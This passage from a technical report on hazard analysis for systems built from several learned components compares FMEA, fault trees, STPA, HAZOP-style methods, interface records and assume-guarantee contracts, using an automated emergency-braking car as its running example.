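Their example is a quarry where driverless vehicles carry crushed rock from a movable crusher to a fixed one. A fleet control system sends the vehicles their missions over a wireless network, while people drive the excavator and wheel loader that load the vehicles. A worker can also take over one vehicle at a time with a handheld remote control. At the micro level, this takeover involves only the remote control and the vehicle. The meso level also includes the fleet control system, so the analyst has to ask what happens if that system keeps sending missions to a vehicle that someone is steering remotely.

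Miller and Nagy, in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, propose a method for US Navy safety reviews that starts from the people who supervise a system. Reviewers are supposed to inspect the code of critical functions that run without human monitoring, which is impractical when the behaviour comes from training. The alternative is to make the function less autonomous by having a person monitor it. The analyst fills in a table in which each row lists something the system must be able to do, the component that does it and the person who supports that component. In the last column, the analyst assesses whether that person can observe what the component is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it to do something else.

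Miller and Nagy apply the method to robots that deliver packages. In most rows, they conclude that the user interface gives people enough insight and control. For the step in which computer vision identifies the customer, they suggest that a person check the match. They add that such a check may not be feasible in other systems, in which case the system's owners may have to accept the risk. It is not feasible in the braking example, because a driver cannot inspect a detector's output in the fraction of a second before the car brakes.

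The delivery table also shows that going through a system row by row can miss risks that come from combining components. The table marks the software that chooses the routes as needing no special attention because it is an ordinary optimiser, not a learned model. But the optimiser presumably uses the probabilities that the learned model in the previous row estimates for each leg of a route. If it picks the route with the best estimated chance of success, it will tend to favour routes whose chances the model has overestimated.

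SafeSoS is better for deciding what belongs on the map and whom to ask, while interdependence analysis is better for finding where a person could still intervene. Neither has an obvious place to record that components have shared origins, such as common training data. Under SafeSoS, the training data of the camera and lidar detectors would appear in two separate micro-level descriptions, and somebody would have to compare them. Miller and Nagy recommend adding a column for suspected root causes, where the analyst could record such a link after finding it. The published evidence for both methods consists of worked examples, which show that people can use the methods but not that analysts who use them find more than those who don't.

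### What to record about each interface

Every arrow on the map that carries data needs a record of what the receiving component may rely on. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) provides the best evidence on what such records tend to lack. It reports interviews with 20 practitioners about problems that arose because data scientists, software engineers or operations staff had made a wrong assumption about part of a system. The interviews yielded 140 such mismatches and 232 pieces of information that nobody had passed on.

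The largest group of mismatches, 36%, concerned the trained model itself. Of these, 17% involved missing test cases and test data, 17% missing specifications, 14% how to interpret the output, 11% evaluation results such as false positive rates, and 8% version information. One software engineer had never been able to get a description of the components from the data scientists, or a reasonable test to run on them. An interviewee from operations described models that received data through a complicated pipeline during development but were supposed to take it directly from the sensors in use.

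In a follow-up survey with 31 responses, 14 of 16 data scientists and all 10 software engineers rated specifications of upstream and downstream components as important or very important. The sample is small, and the interviewees were contacts of the researchers. Lewis and colleagues also counted only problems that sharing information would have prevented, so their figures leave out cases where nobody had the information, which probably include most shared blind spots.

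*Towards an Interface Description Template for Reusing AI-enabled Systems* (Shadab and Salado, 2020) proposes a template for components that move from one system to another. It combines the interface control document, in which engineers traditionally list details such as voltages, connectors and data formats, with the model card, a short document about a model's intended use, training data and measured performance. Shadab and Salado also add fields of their own, including one for how other parts of the system filter or transform inputs from the surroundings before they reach the component, which would have helped the interviewee from operations. They call the template ongoing work, and several of its fields apply mainly to components that keep learning while in use. They want the template mainly because a component with AI may give wrong outputs without signalling a malfunction, a concern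 that applies much more widely.

Nine fields are enough for a record in the braking example. The first is the meaning of the output, which its type and unit don't fully specify. A distance of 20 metres could be measured from the camera or from the bumper, and a probability of 0.9 could be the chance that an object is present or that the object is a person. The second is the operating conditions, including those the supplier excludes.

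The record should break down error rates by situation, because some errors do far more harm than others. The National Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and setting stricter limits for those where an error would be worse. The record should give counts as well as percentages, so that readers can see how uncertain each rate is. If a detector misses 9 of 100 partly hidden pedestrians, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 16%. The record should also show how long errors last, since a miss lasting one video frame hardly matters but one lasting a second may be fatal.

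The uncertainty field records the evidence that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The National Academies extend this requirement to outputs other than single probabilities. If a predictor assigns probability 0.99 to a pedestrian heading for one of several places, the pedestrian must go to one of them in 99% of such cases. Calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the data the component will process in use, so the carmaker has a reason to calibrate with recordings from its own cars.

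For unfamiliar input, the record describes what the component does and how well its novelty detector works. The National Academies explain why no such detector is perfect. A model learns only those features of an image that its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones in some other respect, the model may represent it just like a familiar object, in which case the detector raises no alarm. Engineers can test the detector on unusual objects that they kept out of the training data, but the result is valid only if the new objects it meets in use resemble the test objects, which nobody can check before deployment. False alarms matter too, because at 20 frames a second, a false alarm in one of every 1,000 frames means one every 50 seconds on average.

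The timing field gives the age of the data and the interval between messages. The ancestry field covers the training data, the labellers, the base model and the supplier. The list of known consumers includes what each has come to rely on. The version field identifies the one trained model that all the other entries describe.

### The record for the camera-to-predictor link

The values below are invented, but they agree with those in the earlier calculations.

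| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the output | Objects ahead of the car. Positions are in metres from the front bumper to the nearest point of the object. The probability is the chance that a real object is there, of whatever kind. An empty list means that the detector found nothing, which is no evidence of a clear road while the novelty alarm is on. |
| Operating conditions | Public roads by day and night, speeds up to 60 km/h, objects 2 to 60 m away. The supplier excludes falling snow, indoor car parks and a low sun ahead of the car. |
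| Error types and rates | Of 1,000 test pedestrians, the detector missed 8 of 800 by day and 12 of 200 at night. Counted another way, it missed 9 of 100 who were partly hidden and 11 of 900 in full view. Of the 20 misses, 15 lasted longer than half a second. Positions are on average 0.5 m too far away. False objects appear once per 400 km by day and once per 150 km at night. Wheelchair users: not measured. |
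| Calibrated uncertainty | Of the objects with a stated probability of 0.9, 94% are real by day and 74% at night. |
| Behaviour on unfamiliar input | The novelty alarm went off for 85 of 100 unusual objects kept out of training. It gives a false alarm on one frame in 100,000, or about every 83 minutes. The detector goes on sending lists during an alarm. |
| Timing | One list every 50 milliseconds, with the time at which the camera took the image. Lists arrive up to 80 milliseconds after that time. |
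| Ancestry | A public base model, which the supplier adapted with its own street scenes. The company that drew the boxes also works for the lidar supplier. |
| Known consumers | Path predictor 2.3, whose developers trained it on this version's output and which subtracts 0.5 m from each distance. The braking rule. The headlamp control. |
| Version | Detector 4.1. After any retraining, new camera or change in image compression, the carmaker must repeat the measurements. |

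An engineer who learns that the supplier has corrected the half-metre error can see from this record that the predictor must change too. The designers of the braking rule can treat a night-time 0.9 as 0.74. The predictor's developers know to allow for the 80-millisecond delay, during which the car travels 1.1 metres at 50 km/h. The ancestry field is useful mainly for comparison, when the same labelling company appears in the lidar detector's record.

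The record includes an entry for wheelchair users because readers can easily mistake a missing entry for a sign that there is no problem. Writing "not measured" takes the supplier little effort and shows the carmaker which measurement to request. Keeping the entries up to date is harder. According to Ozkaya, the Software Engineering Institute turned the findings of Lewis and colleagues into seven machine-readable descriptors. If the record is machine-readable, a program can block the installation of detector 4.2 alongside a predictor whose record names version 4.1.

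### Contracts between components

Engineers can make parts of the record precise enough to reason with by writing them as contracts. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a contract as assumptions about a component's inputs and guarantees about its outputs that hold whenever the assumptions do. The camera detector's contract might assume daylight and a pedestrian in full view within 60 metres, and guarantee that the list contains the pedestrian, with a position accurate to within one metre. The path predictor's contract might assume positions accurate to within one metre, and guarantee a path accurate to within 1.5 metres for the next two seconds.

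The detector's guarantee matches the predictor's assumption, so the two contracts combine into one for the pair. The combined contract guarantees that in daylight, with the pedestrian in full view within 60 metres, the predicted path is right to within 1.5 metres. It omits the intermediate positions because they concern only the link between the two components. Combining contracts in this way restores some of the reasoning from parts to whole that ordinary specifications allow.

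A component violates its contract only if the assumptions hold and the guarantee fails, so at night the camera detector satisfies this contract whatever it outputs. A supplier could achieve perfect compliance by narrowing the assumptions until they rarely held. The carmaker therefore needs to know how often the assumptions hold on real roads and what the system does when they don't.

Vin and colleagues built a tool for such contracts and tried it on a simulated emergency braking system that keeps its distance from the car in front. A radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system each estimate the distance, and the software takes the median (the middle value). The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. Nobody guarantees anything about the camera. But if two of the three values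 lie within, say, one metre of the true distance, the median must too. The software's estimate is therefore accurate when both makers' conditions hold, however wrong the camera's estimate is.

Both conditions held in 35% of the simulated situations. The tool could skip these and spend all its test time on the other 65%. After eight hours it guaranteed that the car would keep its distance in at least 94.59% of situations, compared with 91.55% from testing alone. For the drone, the corresponding figures were 99.81% and 99.61%.

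These gains depend on the sensor makers' guarantees being true, which Vin and colleagues assumed. They also simulated the camera system by adding random noise to the true distance, instead of using a trained model. The case shows how to design around a learned component that has no guarantee. The approach works because the other two sensors are trustworthy under known conditions, whereas all three detectors in the braking example are learned.

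### Perception contracts

A fixed error limit, such as one metre, does not suit every situation. An error of two metres is harmless if the car ahead is 80 metres away but dangerous if it is five metres away. Miao and colleagues use a more flexible limit, the perception contract, which gives a set of permitted outputs for each true state of the car and its surroundings. The contract must satisfy both conformance, which means the perception software's actual output always lies in the permitted set, and correctness, which means the controller keeps the car safe whichever permitted output it receives. Engineers can check correctness by analysing the controller and the car's dynamics, but they have to rely on data to check conformance.

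Nobody knows the true state while the car is driving, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse to find which true states could have produced a given output. A neural network trained on about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states supplies a set of candidates. The software then picks the riskiest candidate, for example the one in which the car ahead is closest, and steers and brakes as if it were true.

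Miao and colleagues tested the correction in 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect information from the simulator, the car finished all 54 safely. With the learned perception models, it finished only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%) and lengthened the driving time by 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to non-conformance, meaning that the true state was not always among the candidates. On test data from new scenarios, the candidates included the true state 91.2% of the time.

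Each of the three steering controllers had 15 unsafe scenarios. The correction made all 15 safe with one controller, 12 with another and only six with the third, although the perception models were the same throughout. Whether an error is tolerable depends on the component that receives it, which is a good reason to list consumers in the interface record.

The method also requires that any action safe in the riskiest state is also safe in less risky states. This is reasonable for a car following another, since braking a little too early seldom causes harm. The braking example does not meet the requirement, because of the lorry behind. The designers would need a measure of risk that covers both a missed pedestrian and a needless stop, and there may be states in which no single action is safe for every candidate.

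### Combining statistical guarantees

Learned components rarely satisfy a contract every time, so a realistic contract includes a probability. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success for each subtask given to a team of learned agents. Two of its contracts can be combined only if they cover separate events. This condition is better suited to teams that divide up a job than to three detectors that watch the same pedestrian.

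Vin and colleagues use a rule that applies more widely. If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both do so with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Suppose that four components are each right 99% of the time. In the worst case, their errors never coincide, so at least one component is wrong in 4% of cases and the guarantee for all four together is 96%. With the 30 components of a large perception system, the guarantee drops to 70%.

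The percentages must all refer to the same mix of situations. If a camera detector is right in 99% of a supplier's test scenes and a predictor is right in 99% of a university's recordings, the two figures cannot be combined into a 98% guarantee. Figures from tests also carry a statistical confidence, and these confidence levels multiply if the teams gathered their evidence independently. In the emergency braking case, two pieces of evidence, each at 99.9% confidence, gave 99.8% for the whole. The components may still fail together even when the evidence was gathered independently.

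When every component in a chain must be right, independent errors give a result only slightly better than the worst case. The four components would all be right in 96.06% of cases if they failed independently, compared with the guaranteed 96%. The maximum is 99%, reached when all the errors fall on the same cases. Dependence matters far more where one component is supposed to catch what another misses. Two detectors that each miss 2% of pedestrians will both miss 0.04% of them if their errors are independent, but 2%, or 50 times as many, if they always miss the same people.

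## Finding dangerous combinations by hazard analysis

The influence map shows what can affect the brake command, but not which combinations of influences are dangerous. To find those, the analyst has to search the map for failure paths. Safety engineers have several procedures for this, which differ mainly in whether the search starts from a failed component, a harmful event, a command or a message.

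### Failure tables and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from components. The analyst fills in a table with one row for each way a component can fail, recording the effect, its severity and a remedy. *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007) gives an example row for a nuclear reactor. If the mechanism that moves the control rods fails, the reactor can overheat, and the remedy is a design that inserts the rods when the mechanism fails.

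In the braking example, one row of the table would cover the camera detector missing a pedestrian. The analyst would probably call the effect minor, because the lidar and radar detectors can still report the person, and would rate a miss by either of those detectors the same way. Each row is correct as long as everything else works, but the table has no row for a person whom all three detectors miss.

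A fault tree starts from one harmful event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In Redmond's example, harm occurs if failures 1 and 2 coincide or if failures 3 and 4 coincide, so engineers must rule out one failure from each pair. A tree for "the car hits a pedestrian without braking" would have a branch for all three detectors missing the person. An analyst who starts from a component instead can spend days on a failure that harms nobody. Redmond considers fault trees among the most efficient methods because every step adds to what the analyst knows about a harm that matters.

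The branches of a fault tree normally end in component failures, but a system can fail without any component failing. This happened when a lorry hid a traffic light while it was changing and the tracker restored the earlier green signal. An analyst could add "the light changes while a lorry blocks the view" to a fault tree, but would have to think of it first, because the procedure does not prompt a search for such events.

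### STPA: starting from the commands

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its standard text is a 2018 handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. STPA treats accidents as control problems, in which a person or machine gives a command that is wrong for the situation or fails to give one that is needed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's four steps.

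The analyst begins by identifying the losses, which are the outcomes that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that can lead to them. In the braking example, the losses are injury to someone on the road and injury to someone in the car or the vehicle behind. One hazard is that the car is approaching a person and can no longer stop in time. The other is that the car slows too sharply for the vehicle behind. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) repeats the handbook's tests for a hazard, which must be a state of the whole system, lead to a loss in some worst case, and be something to prevent. "The camera detector misses a pedestrian" is not a hazard by these tests because it describes a cause inside one component. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a person".

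The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what information comes back. The braking rule commands the brakes. The detectors and the path predictor supply the rule's picture of the road, which STPA calls the process model. The driver can also brake or accelerate. At the level above, the carmaker's engineers approve new versions of each detector, so "install the update" is also a command. That command is unsafe if it installs the new camera detector while the predictor still subtracts half a metre.

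In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could lead to a hazard if the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration. Each answer is an unsafe control action. The last step looks for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act in that way, or why a safe command might not take effect. For the brake command, the result could look like this:

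| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | One loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The rule gives no brake command although a person is in the car's path | A low sun blinds the camera. The camera detector's novelty alarm goes on, but the rule does not use the alarm and counts the empty list as evidence of a clear road. |
| Given | The rule commands hard braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind | The radar detector reports a metal plate in the road as an obstacle. |
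| Given too late | The rule commands braking for a person when the car is already too close to stop | The waiting times in several components add up. |
| Stopped too soon | The rule releases the brakes while a person may still step into the car's path | A person who had stopped to let the car pass takes its slowing as an invitation to cross. |

No component is faulty in the third scenario. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a child steps out 19 metres ahead. The camera detector's list arrives 80 milliseconds after the image, within its limit. The predictor needs five lists to estimate a path, which takes another 200 milliseconds. To avoid stopping for false objects, the rule waits until four predictions in a row show a collision, which adds 150 milliseconds. The brakes take 150 more to reach full force. The car covers 8.1 metres in these 580 milliseconds. Braking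 at 8 metres per second squared, it needs another 12.1 metres to stop, or about 20 metres in total, so it hits the child at about 15 km/h.

Every component has met its own specification, and an FMEA table would have no row for this accident. The remedy is to limit the total delay to 500 milliseconds so that the car can stop within 19 metres. No single supplier could have set that limit. The engineers could meet it by having the rule act on the first prediction, which would let the car stop after 18.0 metres. But the car would also brake for momentary false detections, possibly with a lorry close behind.

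The fourth scenario contains a feedback loop that the predictor's developers may not have considered. The detectors correctly report a person standing at the kerb. The predictor forecasts that the person will stay there, as most people who have just stopped do, so the rule releases the brakes. But the person has seen the car slow down and steps out. The person's movements alone gave no reason to forecast this, because the car's braking had changed what the person was going to do.

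A disadvantage of STPA for systems like this one is that the analyst applies the four questions to commands, and the detectors and the predictor issue no commands. Their errors come up only in the last step, as possible reasons for an unsafe command, so the analyst still has to think of them. In the two other methods, the analyst asks questions about every message or every stage of training, and so has many more questions to answer.

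### A HAZOP for learned components

Hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team of experts goes through each part of a plant and combines guide words, such as "no", with the quantities that matter there, such as "flow". The team then asks what could cause "no flow" and what would follow. Redmond notes that the procedure takes a lot of time, considers only one deviation at a time, and misses hazards if the guide words are badly chosen.

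*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP into a method called HILLS. The method is to divide a system into three levels and carry out a HAZOP at each. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock using a camera and YOLO, an object-detection model.

| Level | What the team examines | Example of a deviation | Cause | Remedy |
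|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Hardware, users, data transmission | "No action" on the link from camera to classifier, so the vehicle strays | The camera briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, preparation, settings, deployment | "Wrong label", so predictions are less accurate | People make labelling mistakes | A check of the labels |
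| Inside the model | Layers, or blocks of layers in larger models | "Wrong extracting", so image information is lost | An unsuitable setting in a layer that condenses the image | A different type of layer |

Qi and colleagues gave some old guide words new meanings. "Less", which used to mean too little water or additive, now means too little data. "Part of" now refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (some of the data cannot be labelled) and "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data). They call problems at the two lower levels latent hazards, because a bad label can cause harm only once a model trained on it controls something.

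To connect the three sets of results, Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guide word at two levels. For instance, "no localisation" at the lifecycle level may be causally linked to "no action" at the system level. They concede that choosing guide words is subjective and that two experts may use different words for the same cause, in which case this approach would miss the link. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to causes and effects, but its probabilities are only illustrative.

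The lifecycle level is the most useful addition, because neither fault trees nor STPA prompts the analyst to ask about labelling. A result such as "low prediction accuracy" is too vague for a safety analysis, so the team should state which cases the model will get wrong. With several learned components, it is also better to go through the lifecycle once for all of them together. In the braking example, one entry for labelling would cover the company that labelled data for both the camera and lidar suppliers. Combining "incomplete" with "labels" would prompt the team to ask which people the company left out, and the answer would apply to both detectors.

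### Redmond's search through the interfaces

In his master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School on military systems of systems, Redmond argues that joining systems creates new ways for harmful events to happen but no new kinds of harmful event, because every dangerous release of energy could already come from one of the individual systems. For example, a destroyer can fire a missile at the wrong target by itself, but once a surveillance aircraft supplies its target data, a mistake on the aircraft can cause the same launch. The analyst can therefore take the list of possible harms from the individual systems' safety analyses and concentrate on the new ways they could happen.

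He distinguishes six kinds of hazard, each of which has a counterpart in the braking example:

| Kind of hazard | How it arises | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-system | One system causes it without the others | A brake sticks |
| Interface | A failure passes through a defined connection and causes harm elsewhere | The camera detector misses a person, and the rule does not brake |
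| Proximity | One system affects another outside any defined connection | Dimmed headlamps darken the camera's next image |
| Resource | A shared resource runs short, or two systems claim the same part of it | The lidar detector's work slows the camera detector on their shared processor |
| Reconfiguration | The set of connected systems changes, and knowledge of their state is lost | The predictor restarts and loses track of a pedestrian |
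| Interoperability | The receiver interprets a message differently from what the sender meant | The predictor subtracts half a metre from a distance that is already correct |

Redmond's technique covers only interface hazards. The analyst lists the systems and every possible connection between them, including rarely used ones, and then fixes a vocabulary for messages and guide words. The wording must be consistent because the search will not match "Target Location" in one system's description with "Location of Target" in another's.

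The analyst then examines each system separately and records which harms it can cause, which wrong inputs would lead to those harms or to wrong outputs, and which outputs can go wrong because of a failure inside the system. Finally, a program joins these records. It starts from a wrong input that leads to harm, looks for a system that could send that input, and continues backwards until it reaches an internal failure.

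The guide word "subtle incorrect" means a wrong value that the receiver cannot recognise as wrong. It is probably the most important guide word for learned components. In the braking example, the record for the rule would link a subtly incorrect predicted path to a failure to brake. The record for the predictor would link a subtly incorrect position to a subtly incorrect path, and the record for the camera detector would list gaps in its training as a possible cause of subtly incorrect positions. Together, the three records form a failure path from gaps in the training images to a failure to brake for the pedestrian.

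Redmond tried the technique on the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, with 11 component systems and seven kinds of message. His program found 364 interface hazards. In one of the highest-ranked, a destroyer reports the wrong type of target and a Patriot missile battery hits a friendly system. He then added an imaginary launch detector with one possible wrong output, and the program found 18 more hazards without any change to the other records. The data were simplified and may not match the real system, and the program searched only for some patterns of failure. The trial shows that the search works as a procedure, but not that the hazards it found are real or that the list is complete.

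Analysts can replace one record and rerun the search, which would suit components that different suppliers retrain at different times. This works only if each record stays valid when other components change, which is not always true of learned components. The guide words cover only wrong inputs, so the analyst would have no entry for the harm done by correcting the half-metre error. An extra guide word, such as "changed", would prompt the analyst to consider that harm. Redmond says that finding the other kinds of hazard will probably take at least four more techniques.

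### Prompts for language-model agents

Guide words such as "late" and "less" suit signals and measurements, but language-model agents exchange free text, which can go wrong in ways these words may not bring to mind. Analysts can also consult two published lists of failures for ideas.

The MAST taxonomy comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). Expert annotators read about 150 records of agents working together on tasks such as programming, and sorted the failures they found into 14 types under three headings: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. In a test of the finished list, different annotators mostly assigned the same types to the same records, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

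The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a shorter list of six failure types in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). It based the list on existing research and on reasoning about agents that work within one organisation, not on counts of failures in recorded runs. The list includes monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same or similar models fail together, and conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them.

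MAST provides better evidence than the Gradient Institute's list that its failures occur, but its annotators looked for failed tasks, and a common failure in programming may be harmless elsewhere. The Gradient Institute's list is based on less data but focuses more on dangerous combinations. An analyst can take each entry from either list and ask, for each link on the influence map, whether that failure could lead to a hazard. Suppose one agent summarises a patient's records and another recommends a dose. MAST includes cases in which an agent withholds information, so the analyst would ask what happens if the summary omits an allergy.

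### What the methods have found

The best-known result for STPA comes from Google, where, Mylius reports, two engineers working part-time for five months applied it to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and if Google had known about these from the start, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is a good result for a small effort, but the judgement about the incidents was made in hindsight, and nobody seems to have spent the same five months on another method for comparison. John Thomas, one of the two people who wrote the account, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

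Mylius applied STPA to a language-model agent that does research inside an AI company while other models and people monitor it. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then traced one loss and one hazard to four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, a software bug causes a memory reset to fail, and no feedback shows the failure. In another, the team that can shut the agent down delays because of commercial pressure, which can happen without any component malfunctioning. Mylius points out that a published safety argument for the same system had not made several of these factors explicit. That argument was not meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison doesn't show that STPA is better than another careful method. Mylius says other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

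Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They trained one model to control a simulated delivery drone for its whole flight. This left no internal commands to examine, so they divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For each phase, they asked how the drone's actions could become unsafe, then varied the flight conditions to look for the causes.

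The drone got past a single tree in all 20 flights in still air, although it sometimes came closer than the 25-centimetre minimum. It got past a cluster of three trees in 90% of flights. Wind had a larger effect. The drone succeeded in 95% of flights at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, as long as the obstacles resembled those in training.

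That limit seems too generous for the number of flights. If the 95% also comes from 20 flights, the drone failed once, and the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%. Senczyszyn and colleagues also did not compare their procedure with an ordinary test in different winds, which might have revealed the same weakness. They planned to retrain the drone with more wind but did not report the results. The trial does show how an analyst can use an unsafe control action to design an experiment when there is nothing inside the component to examine.

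All of this is evidence that the methods can find hazards. Qi and colleagues did not measure how HILLS compares with other methods either. None of these trials began with a system whose dangers were already known, so we can't tell how many the analysts missed.

### The cost, and the use of language models to reduce it

The number of scenarios grows quickly, and it depends more on the number of commands than on the number of components. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) considers a small system with five components and 20 commands. Asking four questions about each command can produce 80 unsafe control actions, and considering four types of scenario for each of these can produce 320 loss scenarios. The braking example also has five components, learned or fixed, but analysing only the brake command gives four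 unsafe control actions and 16 scenarios by the same calculation.

When analysts question every input, the number of cases grows even faster if they consider more than one deviation at a time. In Redmond's example, a system with ten inputs and ten guide words has 100 single deviations, 9,000 combinations of two inputs and 720,000 of three. The last two figures count the same combination again for each order of its inputs. Without the repeats there are 4,500 and 120,000, which is still far too many for people to examine one by one.

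Some researchers therefore have language models write the first draft. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the STPA handbook. The unsafe control actions it produced included a brake command during the take-off run. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

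The second result is better evidence about the judges than about the model. The researchers had included hazards from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about these instead of the aircraft. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data because of a communication error. The judges rated all 22 correct and useful, though none would help an engineer working on wheel brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that the handbook's examples may also have been in the model's training data.

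Drafting with a language model also makes it easy to produce too many hazards, and experts still need time to judge them. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They considered 20 groups of people the app might affect, found 145 possible losses and generated 1,159 hazards, in a few minutes and for less than two dollars. With people supervising, the model then merged these into 50. Some were useful, such as the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring, describe a missing feature and would fail the handbook's tests for a hazard.

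The methods also provide little information about how likely a scenario is, and STPA produces no probabilities. Mylius defends this, arguing that data about rare and severe events are too sparse for anything better than expert judgement. That is reasonable for an unprecedented accident, but the designers in the braking example need numbers because they have to weigh missed pedestrians against needless stops. A hazard analysis can give them a list of the rates worth measuring.

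### Pruning the list and deciding when to stop

Mylius recommends pruning at the third step of STPA. The analyst draws the full control structure but keeps only the unsafe control actions that could lead to the losses that matter most. Pruning earlier, by leaving components off the diagram, would be riskier because a component that seems harmless may be part of a dangerous loop, as the headlamps are. Some questions also have no sensible answer, so Mylius marks the duration of the memory reset as not applicable because a reset either happens or doesn't.

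Analysts can then group the remaining scenarios. Many of Redmond's 364 hazards were nearly the same, and he recommends that a future program show similar ones together. For a learned component, grouping scenarios by remedy makes sense. If ten scenarios all depend on the camera detector sending an empty list when it cannot see, one change to how the rule treats the novelty alarm may deal with all ten.

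HILLS and Redmond's technique both have rules for stopping early, and each rule has a weakness. In HILLS, Qi and colleagues let a team skip the inside of the model if remedies at the higher levels cover every hazard. This saves work, but the team needs evidence that those remedies are effective. For example, a second sensor is a poor reason to stop if its detector learned from the same faulty labels as the first.

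Redmond's rule limits the length of the failure path. He uses the five probability ratings of a US military safety standard, which range from "frequent" to "improbable" (less than one chance in a million over the life of the item). In one of his schemes, each further event in a path lowers the rating by at least one level, so a path with five events is always improbable and the program does not need to search longer paths.

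This fails if some events are almost certain to follow from the one before. A predictor that accepts every position it receives will pass on any wrong one, so its step makes the path longer but no less likely. Redmond recognises that a chain of such steps could keep the same rating however long it became, but dismisses this as unlikely in practice, although it is common with learned components.

Stopping at a cause that someone can act on is safer. The late braking leads to a 500-millisecond limit on the total delay. The shared labelling company leads to measuring how often the camera and lidar detectors miss the same people, and the pedestrian who misreads the slowing car leads to a closed-track test. If nobody can act on the cause, as with a child who runs out two metres ahead of the car, the carmaker has to accept the remaining risk explicitly or lower the car's speed in places where children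 are likely. Redmond also requires analysts who cannot cover the whole system to identify the parts they leave out. If they never examined the driver's commands, for instance, the record should list them as "not analysed", just as the camera detector's record lists "not measured" for wheelchair users.

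## Following an error through a chain of components

A hazard analysis shows which errors could lead to harm, but not how often they do. In the braking example, a camera detector's error can reach the brakes only through the path predictor and the rule, and either can change the error.

### What can happen to an error

A later component may correct the error. If the camera detector misses a cyclist in one image out of five, the predictor can still work out the cyclist's path from the other four positions. The error may also pass through unchanged. For example, if the detector places a person one metre too far to the left, the predicted path may be one metre too far left as well.

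Small errors can also grow, because the predictor has to estimate speed from positions. Suppose it compares the first of five lists with the last, which comes 200 milliseconds later. If the first position is 10 centimetres too far left and the last is 10 centimetres too far right, the estimated sideways speed is wrong by one metre per second. Two seconds ahead, the predicted position is wrong by about two metres, which is enough for the predictor to place a person who is standing on the pavement in front of the car.

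Some errors mainly delay a decision. Under the rule, the car brakes once four predictions in a row show a collision. If the third prediction is wrong, the count starts again, so the car brakes after the seventh prediction instead of the fourth. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 2.1 metres during this 150-millisecond delay.

An error in one component can also cause a different kind of error in the next. If the detector labels a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, the predictor may output a path along the lane instead of across it. An engineer who sees only the wrong path may look for the fault in the predictor, and will not find it by testing the predictor on correctly labelled people.

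### Calculating the error rate of a chain

To calculate how often the chain goes wrong, an analyst needs the predictor's error rate for each kind of output it can receive. Suppose that the camera detector labels 95% of pedestrians correctly, mislabels 3% and misses 2%. The predictor gives a wrong path for 4% of the correctly labelled pedestrians, 50% of the mislabelled ones and all of those the detector missed. For 1,000 pedestrians, the numbers are:

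| Camera detector's output | Pedestrians | Predictor's error rate | Wrong paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 950 | 4% | 38 |
| Wrong label | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Nothing | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 7.3% | 73 |

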